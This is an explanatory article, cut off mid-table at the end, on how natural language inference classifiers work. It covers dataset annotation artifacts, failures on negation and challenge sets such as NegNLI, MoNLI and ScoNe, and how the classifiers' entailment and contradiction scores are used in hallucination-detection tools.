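# Where natural language inference models go wrong on negation, sarcasm and complex sentences, and how far to trust their labels

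## What an entailment or contradiction label says, and which tools use it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, relate in meaning. The premise is assumed to be true. The hypothesis is labeled entailment if a reader of the premise would take it to be true, contradiction if the reader would take it to be false, and neutral if the reader could not tell. Researchers took up the task in the early 2000s as a test of language understanding. Other software now runs NLI models over thousands of sentence pairs and acts on the labels.

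In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) illustrate the labels with one premise, a photo caption about two dogs running through a field, and three hypotheses:

- Entailment: some animals are outside.
- Neutral: a few puppies are chasing a stick.
- Contradiction: the pets are on a couch, sitting down.

Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors, so the first hypothesis holds. The dogs may or may not be puppies, and there may or may not be a stick. No dog can run and sit at the same time. Entailment also has a direction. The caption entails that there are animals outdoors, but animals outdoors need not be two running dogs.

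### What counts as true or false

In logic, a conclusion follows only if it holds in every possible case in which the premises hold. NLI uses a looser standard, which goes back to a 2005 contest called Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE), organised by Dagan, Glickman and Magnini and backed by the European research network PASCAL. Under the rules in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, using ordinary background knowledge, and a very probable inference is enough. One pair has a premise about a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis that the cardinal died in 1993. He could have died of his wounds in 1994, but the annotators marked the pair as true because people would typically infer that he died in 1993. The wording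 barely changed afterwards. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still defines entailment by whether a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

The main contest adopted the three labels in 2008. One example in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, is a report that a tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp. The hypothesis that it killed four boy scouts gets the label "unknown", the paper's name for neutral, because some of the dead could have been adults.

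Contradiction is harder to pin down, because it depends on whether both texts concern the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and one in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they describe the same boat. Without the assumption of a single event, almost nothing except sweeping general statements would contradict anything, but with it, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues resolved this by having both sentences describe the same photo, though the resulting labels can look odd outside that setting. In one pair from their dataset, the premise describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, although both things could happen on the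 same afternoon in different places.

So a contradiction label means that two sentences conflict if they are about the same thing. In the dataset they always are, but a tool that pairs sentences from different documents has to check this itself, or it will collect false contradictions, which are contradiction labels on sentences that could both be true.

The phrase "an ordinary reader" also leaves open whether a label should follow the literal or the intended meaning. Suppose somebody comes in soaked from the rain and remarks, "Lovely weather." The literal meaning contradicts the hypothesis "The weather is bad", while the intended meaning entails it. The RTE definition appeals to how people typically interpret a text, which seems to favour the intended meaning. But annotators see only an isolated line of text, without the speaker's tone of voice or the situation. Bowman and colleagues also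 preferred photo captions partly because captions are fairly literal, so the two readings seldom differ in their data. They differ much more often in reviews, conversations and social media posts. The label doesn't record which reading it is based on.

### Three datasets and the people who wrote them

Modern classifiers learned these conventions from two large datasets that followed RTE. Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI). Williams, Nangia and Bowman then built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI), described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017).

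| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the premises | Who made the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, first contest | 1,367 | Mostly news text | Annotators imitating seven applications, such as question answering |
| SNLI | 570,152 | Captions of Flickr photos | About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| MNLI | About 433,000 | Ten genres of written and spoken American English | A pool of 387 crowd workers |

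RTE's organisers filtered it carefully, discarding about a third of the pairs they had created, but it was far too small to train a neural network. SNLI was large enough, but its captions rarely deal with time, belief or obligation. Williams and colleagues therefore drew on ten kinds of text, though the training portion includes only government reports, *Slate* articles, telephone calls, travel guides and fiction.

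To create the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI, a worker read one line and wrote three new sentences: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The worker therefore normally had the label before writing the sentence. This method produces equal numbers of each label, which is convenient for training but unlike most real collections of documents. For MNLI's development and test pairs, four more workers then chose a label, and the majority choice of the five became the "gold" label. All five agreed on only 58% of pairs. MNLI's 392,702 training pairs were not checked this way, so their labels are the ones the writers intended. In the pairs that Williams and colleagues did check, the majority overruled the writer about 6% of the time.

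### From a pair to a label

An NLI classifier starts out as a general text-reading network such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa. Developers fine-tune it, meaning that they continue its training on labelled pairs. To label a new pair, the program joins premise and hypothesis into one sequence with a separator between them. The network turns the sequence into a list of numbers, and a small final layer reduces that list to three scores, one per label. A function called softmax converts the scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

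$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}$$

If the scores are 3 for contradiction, 1 for neutral and −1 for entailment, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the program reports "contradiction". The 0.867 measures how strongly the trained network favours that label, not the chance that the hypothesis is false.

This works well on MNLI's own held-out pairs. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) lists published accuracies of 86.7% for BERT-large, 90.2% for RoBERTa and 91.1% for DeBERTa-large.

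To use an LLM judge, the user gives a general large language model (LLM) a prompt containing the texts and a description of any labels they choose, and the model answers in words. In *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 methods for detecting invented content in LLM answers, GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers, wrote a short justification and then chose "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention". An LLM judge can read a long document in one go, and the user can change the task by editing a sentence in the prompt.

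That flexibility also makes the results depend on the prompt's wording. Dikaios and colleagues tested five small open models with a single solved example in the prompt. For most of the models, accuracy shifted noticeably with the label of that example, and an entailment example worked best. They also cite earlier MNLI results of about 67% for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. That is far below a fine-tuned classifier, but models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are a poor guide to the strongest LLMs of late 2026.

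### What the tools do with the probabilities

Five uses account for most of the NLI models at work in analysis software:

- To check a summary, a tool takes the source document as premise and each sentence of the summary as hypothesis, and looks for sentences that the source fails to entail.
- To flag invented claims in an LLM's answer, it compares each claim with the evidence the LLM had, or with other answers from the same LLM.
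- To verify a claim, it first retrieves relevant sentences; *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) pairs each scientific claim with the five best matches, one at a time.
- To find contradictions in a set of documents, it runs through pairs of passages, as *CLASH* (2026) does for policy documents, where every LLM judge did better than the NLI classifier.
- To read stance, it writes each possible position as a hypothesis and picks the one with the highest entailment probability, the method of *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026).

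Most of these tools do not stop at the label. They put the three probabilities into a formula, and the formula matters as much as the classifier. A good one to work through is the contradiction score of SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, as Li and colleagues implement it. The idea behind it is that an LLM which knows a fact will repeat it, whereas an LLM which is making things up will make up something different each time. The program therefore asks the LLM the same question five more times, with some randomness in the wording. Each of these samples serves as a premise, and each sentence of the original answer serves as a hypothesis:

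$$s = \max_j \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{sample}_k, \text{sentence}_j)$$

Here $K$ is the number of samples, $k$ indexes the samples and $j$ indexes the sentences of the answer. Suppose the answer has two sentences, one on where a chemist was born and one on where she studied. The five contradiction probabilities for the birthplace sentence are 0.02, 0.05, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, which average 0.03. Those for the university sentence are 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.97 and 0.88, which average 0.76. The score for the whole answer is the larger average, 0.76.

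The calculation doesn't check the facts about the chemist, so if the LLM names the same wrong university six times, the score stays near zero. Because the formula keeps the maximum, a single sentence that the classifier consistently mislabels is enough to give an otherwise sound answer a high score. Li and colleagues measured how well the score separates invented from correct answers by Llama 3.1 8B. The score's AUROC, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation, was 81% on mathematics, 74% on question answering, 64% on summaries and 53% on scientific reasoning.

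Other tools combine the same three numbers differently. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, a smaller benchmark of the same kind, takes 1 minus the average entailment probability. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) subtracts the highest contradiction probability from the highest entailment probability. These formulas can give very different results when the evidence doesn't mention a claim. Suppose the classifier returns 0.10 for entailment, 0.85 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. Cherif's formula gives 0.90, which means the claim is almost certainly invented. The SelfCheckGPT formula gives 0.05, which means there is little cause for concern. The subtraction also gives 0.05, but on a scale from −1 to 1, where it means undecided. A "hallucination score" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the tool handles neutral cases.

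A classifier can label unrelated text a contradiction when it should be neutral. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) checks an LLM's answers against retrieved documents with bart-large-mnli, which gave contradiction probabilities of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated text. The tool therefore scores only entailment. The error probably comes from the training data, MNLI, whose writers always wrote about the situation in the premise, so the classifier had little chance to learn to recognize texts on different subjects.

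### Old classifiers in new tools

The "mnli" in that name refers to the MNLI dataset, on which most of these tools' classifiers were trained. *Trustworthy RAG* and the other tools in the table below all date from 2026. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies bart-large-mnli to financial language. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) uses a DeBERTa classifier to check extracted facts against the sentence they came from. One exception is *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), which uses a classifier trained on four later datasets in its audit of hallucination detectors.

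| Work | Classifier | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | MNLI |
| Cherif | DeBERTa-v3-large | MNLI |
| *Trustworthy RAG* | BART-large | MNLI |
| *Shapley in Context* | BART-large | MNLI |
| *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* | DeBERTa-large | MNLI |
| *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* | DeBERTa-v3-base | MNLI and two later sets |
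| *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* | DeBERTa-v3-large | MNLI and four later sets |
| *Does the Ranking Hold?* | DeBERTa-v3-large | Four later sets, without MNLI |

The choice of classifier can depend on practical constraints. For another of their detectors, Li and colleagues used RoBERTa instead of the usual DeBERTa model because DeBERTa would not run in their software environment.

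You can't tell from accuracy on MNLI's held-out pairs whether such a classifier follows the meaning of a sentence. Those pairs come from the same crowd workers and the same instructions as the training pairs, so a shortcut, a rule that often gives the right label without using the meaning, works on both. For example, a model that has learned to treat "not" in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction will do well wherever the writers tended to contradict a premise by negating it.

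To find out whether a model uses a rule such as "if the hypothesis contains 'not', label the pair a contradiction", researchers build a challenge set of test pairs that the rule gets wrong. For the premise "The shop is closed on Sundays" and the hypothesis "The shop is not open on Sundays", the rule gives contradiction, but any reader would say entailment. A few hundred such pairs are better evidence of whether a model uses the rule than ten thousand ordinary ones. They don't show how often the rule causes errors in practice, because that depends on how common such sentences are in the text being labelled.

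*UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched MNLI for such shortcuts and found ten candidates, including word overlap as a sign of entailment and negation in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction. It then removed each feature from the text and measured whether the model's prediction changed. Nine of the ten had a real effect on BERT and six on RoBERTa.

The RoBERTa model that Li and colleagues load is a fixed file of weights from 2019, so it will still fail any challenge set it failed in 2020. The older results may not hold for the DeBERTa classifiers, which were trained on additional data, so those are worth testing again.

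## How models learned to read "not" as contradiction

The link between negative words and the contradiction label began with the crowd workers who wrote SNLI and MNLI. They had to write a false sentence for every premise, and one of the quickest ways to do that is to deny something in the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, a worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." A poster by Gururangan and colleagues gives another example, in which a worker read about an older man in a red cap and wrote "Nobody wears a cap."

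Both labels are correct, but many workers used negation to write contradictions, so a model trained on their sentences can learn that "not" and "nobody" usually go with contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues call this an annotation artifact, meaning a pattern in a dataset that comes from how the writers worked and lets a model guess the label.

The workers had habits for the other two labels as well. They often wrote true sentences by making the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a guitar to an instrument. Some just deleted words, and 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the rest. To write a sentence that might be true, they added a reason or purpose, such as that the woman sells sticks to help provide for her family. They also had ways of writing false sentences without negation. They said that people were asleep, and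 so not doing what the caption describes, or they wrote about cats, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

Some of these habits may come from the example of the two running dogs in SNLI's instructions. The example's entailed sentence is about animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" both became typical entailment words. But its false sentence, about pets on a couch, has no negative word, so the workers seem to have come up with negation on their own.

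### Guessing the label without the premise

Nobody can label the sentence "The man is asleep" without a premise. A classifier that sees only hypotheses should therefore do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by removing the premises and training fastText, a simple program that looks only at which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently ran the same test in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, using a neural network that reads the sentence in order.

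| Study | Pairs | Accuracy without the premise | Always choosing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| | MNLI, genres seen in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| | MNLI, other genres | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| Poliak and colleagues | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| | MNLI, genres seen in training | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| | MNLI, other genres | 55.2% | 35.2% |

The simple program did almost as well as the network, so most of the information probably lies in the choice of words. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) later reported a similar result for a small network called ELECTRA-small, which scored 89.4% on SNLI with the premise and 61.6% without it. A model that scores 60% on SNLI may therefore not have compared the two sentences at all.

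To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word $w$ in a hypothesis comes with each label $l$:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

With three equally common labels, a word that carries no information scores about 0.33. These are some of the highest scores in SNLI:

| Label | Words and scores |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "instrument" 0.90, "least" 0.90, "Humans" 0.88 |
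| Neutral | "tall" 0.93, "competition" 0.88, "because" 0.83 |
| Contradiction | "Nobody" 1.00, "empty" 0.93, "alone" 0.90, "sleeping" 0.88, "no" 0.84 |

Some of these scores are based on few sentences. The 1.00 for "nobody" comes from 52 occurrences. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, searched a larger part of SNLI and found 592 occurrences of the word, 93% of them in contradictions. No single word accounts for much of the 67%. Gururangan and colleagues note that even the most predictive words are fairly rare, and conclude that the workers used many different tricks.

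Poliak and colleagues also ran the test on eight other datasets. In two of them, SICK and MPE, people judged ready-made pairs instead of writing a sentence to fit a label, and the classifier without the premise did no better than always choosing the most common label. That fits the idea that writing to order causes the artifacts. But it isn't the only cause, because the same classifier scored 87% against a baseline of 65% on SPR, a dataset that a program generated from linguistic annotations. This is partly because some SPR hypotheses, such as those asking whether experts or a campaign were "sentient", need only general knowledge. So a high score without the premise does not always mean that the writers left clues.

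It also doesn't prove that a classifier that sees the premise relies on the clues. To check this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText had got right without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. They then tested three ordinary NLI models from 2016 to 2018 on both groups. The best scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones.

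A gap of more than 23 points suggests that the model relied on the hypothesis. But a model that used only the hypothesis would have failed nearly all the hard pairs, and this one got almost two thirds of them right, so it was using the premise too. Proebsting and Poliak mention a 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger, which also concluded that NLI models can score well without the premise but in practice still use it.

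### Sentences written by language models

LLMs cost less than crowd workers, and researchers now often use them to write training data. To test whether this removes the artifacts, Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's original instructions to three models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Each LLM wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, producing 133,629 training pairs.

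The labels were mostly right. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each set and agreed with 94% of the labels from GPT-4, 90% from Llama and 84% from Mistral, compared with 93% for SNLI. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

But the artifacts were worse. BERT, trained and tested on hypotheses alone, scored 72% on SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the three LLM-written sets. The LLMs repeated themselves far more than people do. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, nearly always to contradict a caption. Using only ten words, a simple word-counting classifier labeled more than 60% of each LLM's sentences correctly, but it barely beat the baseline on SNLI.

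The LLMs differed in how much they used negation. "Not" occurs 8,068 times in Mistral's hypotheses, and 94% of those uses are in contradictions, which makes it a stronger clue than in the human data. GPT-4's ten most common give-away words for contradiction include neither "not" nor "no". A classifier trained on GPT-4's sentences might therefore avoid the "not" shortcut but learn to treat the word "swimming" as a sign of contradiction.

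Part of the repetition probably comes from the set-up. The LLMs were given one premise at a time, so they could not follow the instruction against reusing a sentence, and Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and did not filter the output. Better prompts or newer LLMs may well produce more varied sentences. GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, ahead of even SNLI's, so checking labels does not reveal artifacts. Dataset builders can find them by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone.

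### Adding words that change nothing

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) looked for shortcuts in a model's mistakes. For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, they read 100 MNLI pairs that a leading 2017 network had got wrong and sorted them by likely cause. Word overlap accounted for 29% of the errors, with the network choosing entailment because the two sentences shared many words, or neutral because they shared few. Negation accounted for 13%, real-world knowledge for 12%, and 26% had no obvious cause. In one negation error, the premise says that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* is dwindling, and the hypothesis says that the production "is no longer enthusiastically attended". The hypothesis follows from the premise, but the network chose contradiction.

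Naik and colleagues then built tests to run on any model. For the negation test, they added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set, producing sentences such as "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true." The added phrase is true whatever the premise, so the correct label stays the same.

The average accuracy of the six models fell by about 23 points, from 70.5% to 47.2%, and the network from the error analysis dropped from 74.2% to 39.5%. The test shows that the models were easy to distract, but it is weak evidence that they had learned "not means contradiction". In the same study, adding "and true is true", which has no negative word, cut average accuracy to 53.3%, so about 17 of the 23 points were lost even without "not". The models also wrongly chose neutral more often than before, while they did not wrongly choose contradiction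 more often. Naik and colleagues think that the extra words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise, and that the models fall back on neutral when similarity is low.

Naik and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a copy of the training data with "and false is not true" at the end of each hypothesis. One of the two retrained models recovered almost completely, reaching 68.9% on the negation test. When they replaced the phrase with "green is not red", its score fell back to 49.0%, because it had learned to ignore only the original phrase.

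Much stronger evidence comes from an automated search for the most damaging word. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of putting a single word in front of every SNLI hypothesis that had a given label. The search starts with "the", uses the model's gradients to estimate which word in the vocabulary would push the predictions furthest towards a wrong label, swaps that word in, and repeats. Wallace and colleagues ran the search on two models, ESIM and a decomposable attention model, then tried the words on a third model that wasn't used in the search. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model labelled correctly.

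| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (none) | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| | "nobody" | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| | "championship" | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | (none) | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| | "nobody" | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| | "sleeping" | 6.06 | 15.84 | 28.86 |
| Contradiction | (none) | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| | "joyously" | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

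Here the errors do go towards contradiction. With "nobody" in front, the decomposable attention model labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. The damaging words are also the ones that the workers' habits would predict. "Nobody" has the strongest statistical link with contradiction of any word in SNLI's hypotheses. Wallace and colleagues also tested words taken directly from the top of the ranking by that link, without a search. The model's accuracy on entailment pairs was 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked".

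A few of the words, such as "nobody" and "never", may really deny a sentence when placed at its start, which would make contradiction less clearly wrong. But "championship" and "tv" did just as much damage without denying anything. Pairs that were contradictions to begin with lost much less, between 8 and 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models choose entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a single fixed word can't create that overlap for every pair.

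All of these models predate the BERT-type classifiers in today's tools. *UNMASK* has the most recent measurements for BERT and RoBERTa. In its sample of MNLI, 31.6% of contradictions have a word such as "not", "never" or "didn't" in the hypothesis, and 53% of the hypotheses with such a word are contradictions. A negative word in MNLI therefore predicts contradiction better than chance, but far less reliably than "Nobody" does in SNLI.

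*UNMASK* then used an LLM to rewrite pairs without the negative words while keeping the correct label, as one might by replacing "not open" with "closed". In a check of 100 rewritten pairs, 94 had kept their label. Removing the negative words lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by 7.9 percentage points on average, and BERT and RoBERTa both relied on these words in every training run. The 7.9-point figure is probably somewhat too high for negation alone, because the rewriting sometimes removed other shortcuts too. An average shift of that size will mostly change the labels of pairs that were already close calls.

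RoBERTa did not use three narrower cues that BERT used, one of which was a "no" or "none" in the hypothesis after a word like "there" or "is" in the premise. Neither model used the cue with the strongest link to contradiction, a premise with "all", "always" or "every" and a hypothesis with "no", "none" or "never". That combination occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, which may be why the models did not learn it. A pattern in the training data is not enough to show that a particular model uses it.

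In all of these tests, the correct answer does not depend on the negative word. Naik and colleagues add an irrelevant phrase, Wallace and colleagues add words that are noise, and the *UNMASK* edits keep the label the same. A model can therefore pass by ignoring negation, but it would then treat "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open" as the same sentence. Testing whether a model handles "not" correctly requires pairs in which adding or removing the word changes the correct label.

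## Sentence pairs in which negation decides the answer

The standard NLI datasets contain few pairs in which a negative word changes the correct label. For *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) used a program to detect negative words in the datasets and in large collections of ordinary English. About 9% of sentences in Wikipedia contain a negation, compared with 17% to 30% in books, reviews, conversations and other general text. The share is smaller in RTE and SNLI than in any of these collections. SNLI has hardly any negation because its captions describe what a photo shows.

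Hossain and colleagues then read 100 pairs with negation from each dataset. They called a negation unimportant if removing it left the correct label unchanged. For example, a premise about a man "with no shirt on" performing with a baton entails that a man is doing things with a baton, whether or not he is wearing a shirt.

| Dataset | Sentences with negation | Negations that a reader can ignore |
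|---|---|---|
| RTE | 7.16% | 76% |
| SNLI | 1.19% | 48% |
| MNLI | 22.63% | 52% |

In MNLI, 83% of negations in neutral pairs and 78% in entailments can be ignored, but only 24% in contradictions can. That fits the crowd workers' habit of writing contradictions with "not".

A model can therefore score well on these datasets without handling negation. RoBERTa correctly labelled 87.9% of MNLI's held-out pairs and 88.0% of those containing a negation. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) found a similar pattern in other language tasks. On one set of multiple-choice questions, RoBERTa's F1 score (from 0 to 1, lowered by both wrong choices and missed cases) was 0.62 where the negation was unimportant and 0.47 where it mattered.

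### Four pairs from one

To get more pairs in which negation matters, Hossain and colleagues drew 500 random pairs from each of the three datasets. An annotator added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis, or both, which gave three new pairs for each original. Later papers call the resulting 4,500 pairs NegNLI.

Two annotators labelled every new pair by hand, because the label of the original pair does not determine the labels of the other three. Two original pairs, both entailments, illustrate this. In MNLI, the premise "The lot upon which it is built had been vacant" is paired with the hypothesis "The lot had been vacant." In SNLI, the premise "Two people are working on computers" is paired with the hypothesis "Two people are near the computers."

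| Premise | Hypothesis | Label for the vacant lot | Label for the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Entailment | Entailment |
| With "not" | Original | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Original | With "not" | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| With "not" | With "not" | Entailment | Neutral |

The two sentences about the lot mean nearly the same thing, so they conflict when exactly one of them has "not" and agree otherwise. The sentences about the computers differ in meaning. People working on computers are near them, but people not working on computers may or may not be near them. A rule such as "one 'not' means contradiction" therefore works for the sentences about the lot but fails for those about the computers.

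Hossain and colleagues trained RoBERTa, XLNet and BERT on each original dataset and tested them on the new pairs. XLNet scored about the same as RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary held-out pairs | New negated pairs | Always choosing the most common label on the new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | RoBERTa | 75.8% | 62.5% | 78.9% |
| | BERT | 66.1% | 57.6% | 78.9% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 91.6% | 51.9% | 56.5% |
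| | BERT | 89.9% | 44.4% | 56.5% |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 87.9% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| | BERT | 83.2% | 63.9% | 39.3% |

On the SNLI pairs, both models did worse than a program that always answers "neutral". On the MNLI pairs, they did much better than such a program but still scored about 20 points lower than on ordinary pairs.

In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with BERT and averaged the results of three training runs. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 44.2% on SNLI, from 83.0% to 60.6% on MNLI and from 70.0% to 65.5% on RTE.

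RoBERTa trained on SNLI got 63.6% of the pairs right when only the hypothesis had "not", but about 46% when the premise had it. The captions SNLI uses as premises almost never say what isn't happening, so the model probably had little chance to learn what follows from a negated premise.

Readers can ignore 42% of the negations in NegNLI's SNLI pairs and 43% in its MNLI pairs without changing the answer, so its scores include many pairs that don't test negation. Some labels are also wrong. Hosseini and colleagues cite a pair whose premise says the board of Marks & Spencer will not look again at Philip Green's takeover offer. The hypothesis that Green is not trying to take over the company is labeled entailment, although his offer shows that he is. But a few wrong labels cannot explain a drop of 40 points or more.

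### What retraining on the negated pairs repaired

Hossain and colleagues next added 70% of the new pairs to the original training data and tested the models on the remaining 30%.

| Test pairs from | Model | Trained on the original data | With negated pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | RoBERTa | 64.4% | 88.2% |
| | BERT | 59.3% | 83.8% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 52.0% | 75.3% |
| | BERT | 43.3% | 69.1% |
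| MNLI | RoBERTa | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| | BERT | 63.8% | 66.4% |

After retraining, both models scored higher on RTE's negated pairs than on its ordinary held-out pairs. On SNLI, retraining made up a little over half of the drop. On MNLI it helped very little, and XLNet scored highest, at 70.4%.

Some of the gain may come from learning which labels are common in the new pairs. In the SNLI part, 62% of the pairs with "not" only in the premise are neutral, as are 70% of those with "not" in both sentences. Picking the most common label for each position of "not" would score about 58% on the SNLI pairs and 79% on the RTE pairs. The retrained RoBERTa clearly beat both figures, so it must have learned something more. On the MNLI pairs, this method would score only about 47%, so there was less to gain from it.

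The number of added pairs may matter too, since Hossain and colleagues added only 1,050 to MNLI's 392,702. But the same number helped a lot on SNLI, which has even more training pairs. It remains unclear why the additions helped less on MNLI. Hossain and colleagues suggest that this is because MNLI's sentences are longer and more varied.

### When "not" reverses entailment

Every dog is an animal, so "She has a dog" entails "She has an animal." With negation the direction turns round: "She has no animal" entails "She has no dog", while "She has no dog" leaves open whether she has a cat. In terms of sets, if everything in $A$ is also in $B$, then everything outside $B$ is also outside $A$:

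$$A \subseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; \overline{B} \subseteq \overline{A}$$

Linguists call a word downward monotone if it makes a statement about a general category entail the same statement about a more specific one. "Not" is the most common example, but "every" and "neither" can have the same effect, since "Every animal sleeps" entails "Every dog sleeps." *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) notes that NLI models had performed poorly with these words as well.

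A mistake on negation can let a false claim through a summary checker. Suppose a report on a drug trial mentions "no strokes" and the summary includes the claim "no cardiovascular events". The report doesn't support that claim, because there may have been heart attacks. A classifier that has learned that a stroke is a cardiovascular event, but ignores the "no", will label the claim an entailment.

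Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built MoNLI, a challenge set of such pairs, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They took sentences from SNLI and used WordNet, a database of word relations, to replace one noun with a more general or more specific one. They used each pair in both directions. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails the same sentence with "flowers", but the reverse is neutral.

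MoNLI has 2,678 pairs. In 1,202 of them the changed noun is in the part of the sentence that "not" denies, and the other 1,476 have no such negation. Half the pairs are entailments and half are neutral. All the nouns also occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar words cannot explain a failure. Geiger and colleagues trained four models on SNLI and tested them on both parts:

| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" |
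|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (CBOW) | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% |
| Two-way recurrent network (BiLSTM) | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% |

BERT scored 2.2%, whereas random guessing between the two labels would give 50%. It labelled almost every pair wrongly because it had learned how the nouns were related, for example that flowers are plants, but treated the sentences as if "not" were absent.

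Models trained on SNLI had little to learn from, since only 38 of its pairs have a negation in both sentences. MNLI has about 18,000 such pairs, but when Geiger and colleagues trained on both datasets, the results hardly changed. Most of those pairs probably don't depend on negation reversing the direction of entailment.

The models could learn to handle the negated pairs from direct examples. Geiger and colleagues trained them further on some of these pairs and tested them on pairs with different nouns, so that memorising "plants" and "flowers" would not help. BERT reached 90.0% on the new pairs, and its SNLI accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%. ESIM reached 96.2%, but its SNLI accuracy fell to 56.9%.

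### When two negations meet

A model trained on MoNLI might have learned only to swap the labels whenever "not" appears. That shortcut fails if "not" denies some other part of the sentence, or if two negations cancel out. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tests this with six versions of each of the 1,202 negated pairs in MoNLI. The versions differ in how many negations they contain and in the scope of each negation (the part of the sentence it denies). The labels reverse only if exactly one negation has the changed noun in its scope.

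The table shows one set, slightly shortened. Each hypothesis repeats the premise with "racehorse" in place of "horse". The last three columns give DeBERTa-v3-base's accuracy on all pairs of that type after training on MNLI and two later datasets, after further training on MoNLI, and after further training on NegNLI.

| Premise | Correct label | Standard training | With MoNLI | With NegNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
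| "The cowboy fell off a horse" | Neutral | 82.0% | 96.2% | 91.3% |
| "... did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse" | Neutral | 86.0% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
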